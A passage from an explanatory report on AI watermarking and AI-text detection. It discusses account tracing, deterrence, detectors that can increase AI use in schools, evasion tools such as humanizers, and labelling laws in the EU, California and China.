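| Anthropic's C2PA data | Supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images | Anyone | No, according to Anthropic |

### Can a watermark identify an account?

All of these marks show that a company's AI was involved, but not who was using it, so they do little to deter the person who made the content. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) states that nothing in the mark or its key could reveal a user, an organisation or a chat.

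A company could make its watermark identify the customer without adding anything to the text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that it could give each customer a separate key and then check which key matches. Outsiders can't test whether a company does this, so they couldn't confirm a denial from Anthropic or an accusation from its critics.

Tracing an account this way would take more text than detecting AI use. If a company had 100 million accounts, each with its own key, and checked the 200-token passage against all of them, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce matches with about 1,000 innocent accounts. To reduce the expected number of false matches to 0.01, the company would need a z-score of about 6.4. If 65% of tokens were still green, that would take about 450 tokens, so the company could trace an essay but not a short message. It would also have to be able to identify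 the account's owner, which depends on the checks at sign-up.

Critics object that tracing would expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical documentary filmmaker who records corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass the footage to reporters anonymously. Watermarking rules might reveal her identity even if she never used AI. A teenager writing about abuse at home could face a similar risk if a school or parent could look up who wrote a text.

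A watermark that identifies only the company whose model made a threatening image may be enough for police, who could then request that company's records. Records from Discord helped detectives in Lancaster in a similar way. The company would still have to find the image in its records. Such a watermark would keep ordinary users' identities out of public view, but it would help only in cases serious enough for a police inquiry.

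### Would users change their behaviour?

A watermark can deter only users who know about it and expect someone to check for it and punish them. A hidden watermark does not remind them of this when they make a request. A notice such as "this picture will carry a mark that police can trace" would remind them, but it would itself be a warning of the kind tested in the decoy-website trials.

Some users certainly know about watermarks. Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 set off discussions with thousands of participants, according to Nemecek and colleagues. A tool that claimed to remove the mark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Many of these people were worried about quality or surveillance and did not plan to misuse anything. But their reaction suggests that people who dislike a mark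 may look for a way around it rather than use AI less.

In an OpenAI survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked text, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. The company shelved that earlier watermark. The survey recorded only what users said they would do, and the answers don't separate cheats from honest users who disliked watermarking.

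Few people can currently check text for watermarks. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that most readers cannot test for Claude's mark. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an early text watermark in 2022, said he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because it can miss watermarks and raise false alarms. Even a school with access to Anthropic's detector can identify only Claude's text, because other companies use different keys and methods.

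Suppose a teacher could check for every company's watermark but checked only one essay in five, and half of the positive results led to a penalty (both figures are invented). At OpenAI's detection rate, a student who pasted in a 200-token answer would face an 8% risk of a penalty (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5), or 1.7% if he changed a quarter of the words. Both are far below the roughly 30% at which perceived risk began to matter in the Pathways study. If the teacher checked every essay and acted on every positive result, the risks would be 80% and 17%. That could deter students who don't edit, but it would also mean punishing people based on a single test.

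Sexual deepfakes will often carry no mark. OpenAI's announced measures cover only its own products, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*, and ChatGPT declined the requests to undress people in Reuters' tests. Nudify services have little reason to help anyone trace their customers. People who run an open model on their own computers can usually switch off the marking software. *OpenStamp* (2026) tries to prevent this by building the watermark into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Its mark survived rewording and further training better than earlier attempts, but a user can still download a different model without a mark.

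A label would also do little for a girl whose classmates are passing round a fake nude of her. They may know it is fake and humiliate her with it anyway, and a label could strengthen the excuse that such images are "not real". It would help to correct a teacher or parent who believed the picture was genuine. Nobody needs a watermark to identify the sender if his name is on the message.

Marks may be more useful against hoaxes. A parent who receives a picture of a stranger in the kitchen could check it with OpenAI's public tool, but if frightened will probably call the police first. If the tool finds no mark, the result is inconclusive, so it can't show that a picture is real.

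### How a detector can increase AI use

Schools more often use detectors that need no watermark. GPTZero and Pangram, for example, look for phrases and other features that are common in AI writing. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, use a mathematical model to show that a detector can lead some people to use AI more, however large the penalty.

In the model, a writer decides how much of a task to give the AI and how much to edit the result. He wants good work, dislikes the effort of writing and editing, and faces a penalty if the detector flags his text. The detector flags any text with more than a set amount of one feature. AI text has more of that feature than his own writing does.

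Suppose the detector is triggered by stock phrases, which make an essay worse, and a student's own essay has enough of them to be flagged. The following numbers are invented.

| | Student writes the essay | AI writes the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the ideas | 50 | 55 |
| Harm done by stock phrases | −10 | −30 |
| Effort of writing | −12 | 0 |
| Total with no detector | 28 | 25 |
| Effort of editing out the phrases | −16 | −31 |
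| Total with a detector, after editing | 22 | 24 |

With no detector, the student writes the essay himself, because the AI's stock phrases would spoil it. Once the school introduces a detector, he has to remove stock phrases whether he or the AI writes the essay. Editing removes the AI's main drawback, so he now lets it write the essay because it has better ideas and saves him effort. Any penalty above 4 produces this result. A penalty of 5,000 has no more effect than a penalty of 5, since he avoids either one by editing the essay.

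This result depends on several assumptions. The detector must look for something that makes writing worse, and users must be able to remove it. The effort of removing the AI's extra stock phrases must also be less than the harm they do. In the example, they take 15 more units of effort to remove but do 20 more units of harm. The detector must also flag the text that the student would have handed in if there were no detector, so he is either an honest writer whom it would wrongly accuse or someone who was already using AI for part of the work.

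Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the effect disappears if users can't edit text to evade the detector, or if the feature it looks for makes writing better. This implies the effect shouldn't occur with a watermark that doesn't change quality, because removing the watermark doesn't improve an AI essay and so gives an honest student no new reason to use AI. In this respect, such a watermark is a better basis for enforcement than a detector that looks for suspicious phrases.

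The paper proves that such users can exist but doesn't estimate how many there are. It also assumes that they know exactly what will set off the detector and choose the best response, which describes a careful cheat better than a student who submits a generated essay unread. The detector is more likely to catch an impulsive student, who may not edit at all, but that risk deters him only if he thinks about it beforehand.

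In the model, a detector never increases the feature it looks for. A school might therefore see fewer flagged essays and conclude that students were using AI less, when they were actually using it more and editing better. Jagadeesan and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer-science abstracts, where many more style words became popular and then fell out of use between 2022 and 2025 than in earlier three-year periods. Authors may have learned to delete words that sound like AI, but newer models may also use those words less.

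### What happens in classrooms

No good study seems to have compared student AI use before and after schools introduced detectors or honour codes, with similar schools as controls. Teachers' accounts are more common. Maye (2026), in *AI Detection Pushed My Students to Use AI*, describes the perverse incentives that the model predicts. One teacher's essay can show that this happens, but not how often.

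In another case, a teacher set a trap for AI-written work and identified 33 of 122 papers. The teacher told all the students the result and let them admit to using AI before it meant failing the class. Another 14 came forward, bringing the total to 39%. The trap hadn't caught those 14, so they seem to have confessed because they believed they might be caught and had a way out. But they had already cheated by then, and nobody reported whether they cheated less on the next assignment.

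Students can easily find tools to evade AI detectors. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* describes TikTok and YouTube videos that promote "humanizers", which reword AI text, and "autotypers", which type it into a document at human speed with fake errors and corrections. These tools make evasion quick enough for an impulsive user. Autotypers also weaken an alternative to detectors, checking a document's history for signs that the student wrote it.

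When cheats evade a detector, a larger share of the students it flags are innocent. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, each by a different student, and a detector flags 80% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 160 cheats and 8 innocent students, so about 5% of those it flags are innocent. If the cheats learn to edit and detection falls to 17%, it flags 34 cheats and the same 8 innocent students, so 19% are innocent. An honest student who submits 40 essays during a degree would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

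Even a correct result can lead to an unfair accusation. A detected watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote an essay or heavily edited it, and a student's own essay carries the mark if Claude translated it. Stan (2026) objects in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the mark can flag text the model only proofread. Anthropic replies that correcting a few commas would usually leave too little to detect. Students writing in a second language are at greater risk, because they may rely more on AI for help with wording, and ordinary detectors may mistake their unaided writing for AI text.

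The fear of a false accusation affects many more students than the accusations themselves. Edcafe AI's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* cites a 2026 survey in which 75% of British students who used AI reported significant stress about being wrongly flagged. Some students deliberately write worse in response. Using detectors as a deterrent therefore also harms students who weren't going to cheat.

Some universities have banned or disabled their detectors, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*. A university committee concluded in *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026) that institutions should neither adopt detectors nor use their results as evidence of misconduct. It preferred better assignments, openness about AI use and conversations with students about how they learn. A researcher quoted in Times Higher Education's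 *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* would treat a score above 60% as one indicator among several. Under either position, a university could not punish a student on a score alone, which limits how certain punishment can be.

Honour codes avoid false alarms, but a promise signed in September may have little effect the night before a deadline. Asking students to state whether they used AI when they submit work would put the reminder closer to the decision. A university could test this by randomly assigning classes to a detector, an honour statement or neither. It should measure AI use with anonymous surveys and supervised writing, because the detector's own count would be misleading.

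### Do labelling laws apply to individual users?

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

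A separate part of Article 50 requires those who use AI to disclose deepfakes and some kinds of published text. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* warns companies that a provider's watermark doesn't settle whether they must make their own disclosure. But these duties don't apply to personal, non-professional use, so the Act doesn't require a pupil to label a prank or an essay.

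CREATe, a British research centre, notes that California's AI Transparency Act came into force on the same day. The act also regulates providers, requiring those with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in AI-made images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool to check for them. It doesn't cover text, so it doesn't help against dishonest coursework.

Individuals face these rules mainly through their contracts with AI companies. Providers' terms of service must forbid users to remove watermarks, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. A user who breaks that term could lose their account if the company found out.

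China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, place duties on individuals. People who post AI-made content online must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or hide a label. Providers must add visible labels to many kinds of content and embed hidden data in the file containing the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. This brings the Chinese system closer to tracing individual makers than the European or Californian system.

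Even there, the duty to declare is poorly suited to sexual deepfakes. A boy willing to humiliate a classmate is unlikely to label the picture first, and a label wouldn't make it acceptable.
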